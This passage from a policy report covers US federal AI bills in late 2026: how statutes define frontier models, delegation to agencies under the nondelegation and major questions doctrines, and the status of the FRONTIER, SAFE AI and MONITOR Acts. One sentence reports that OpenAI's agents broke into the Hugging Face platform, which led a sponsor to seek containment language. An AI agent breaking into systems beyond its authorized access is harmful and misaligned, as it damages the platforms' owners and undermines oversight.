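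A statute that regulated "frontier models" without clearly defining the term could lead to the same dispute. If the agency announced that the statute covered models above 3 × 10^25 operations, a developer could argue that Congress had meant only the very largest. Lawmakers can avoid this by explicitly telling the agency to define the term, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does by directing the Secretary to set thresholds.

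Congress also has to decide what the agency may change. The institute warns that an agency with permission to update a compute threshold might not be allowed to respond to a breakthrough by considering something other than compute. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the number of operations but apparently could not replace that number with a hacking test.

Very broad permission is open to legal challenge. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but a statute survives if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have been lenient, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect courts to become stricter. The more recent major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear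 authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

The institute suggests that Congress can get much of the benefit of both approaches by putting a general definition in the statute and expressly authorizing an agency to write and update the details. EO 14110 had this structure, but because both parts were in an executive order, Trump could revoke them with one signature. If Congress had enacted the same definition, a new president could have asked Commerce to change the details, but the definition and the duty would have remained.

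### The bills in December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these federal bills by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Introduced on 25 June and referred to a House committee |
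| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Referred to House committees on 23 July; revised version since released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Recently introduced in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted |

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (govinfo, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The bill had no cosponsors in the summer, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

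The FRONTIER Act started with broader support, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the committee to vote on it in September and to add language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill was still in committee that month.

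Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing system for advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws that text targeted.

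The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Jacobs calls the act "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

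The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grew, or the resources companies put into developing them. Officials could then slow the growth in capabilities as well as update the rules. These limits would work only on companies that American law can reach.

All of these bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year, it would by then be eight times as large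 as when the bill became law.
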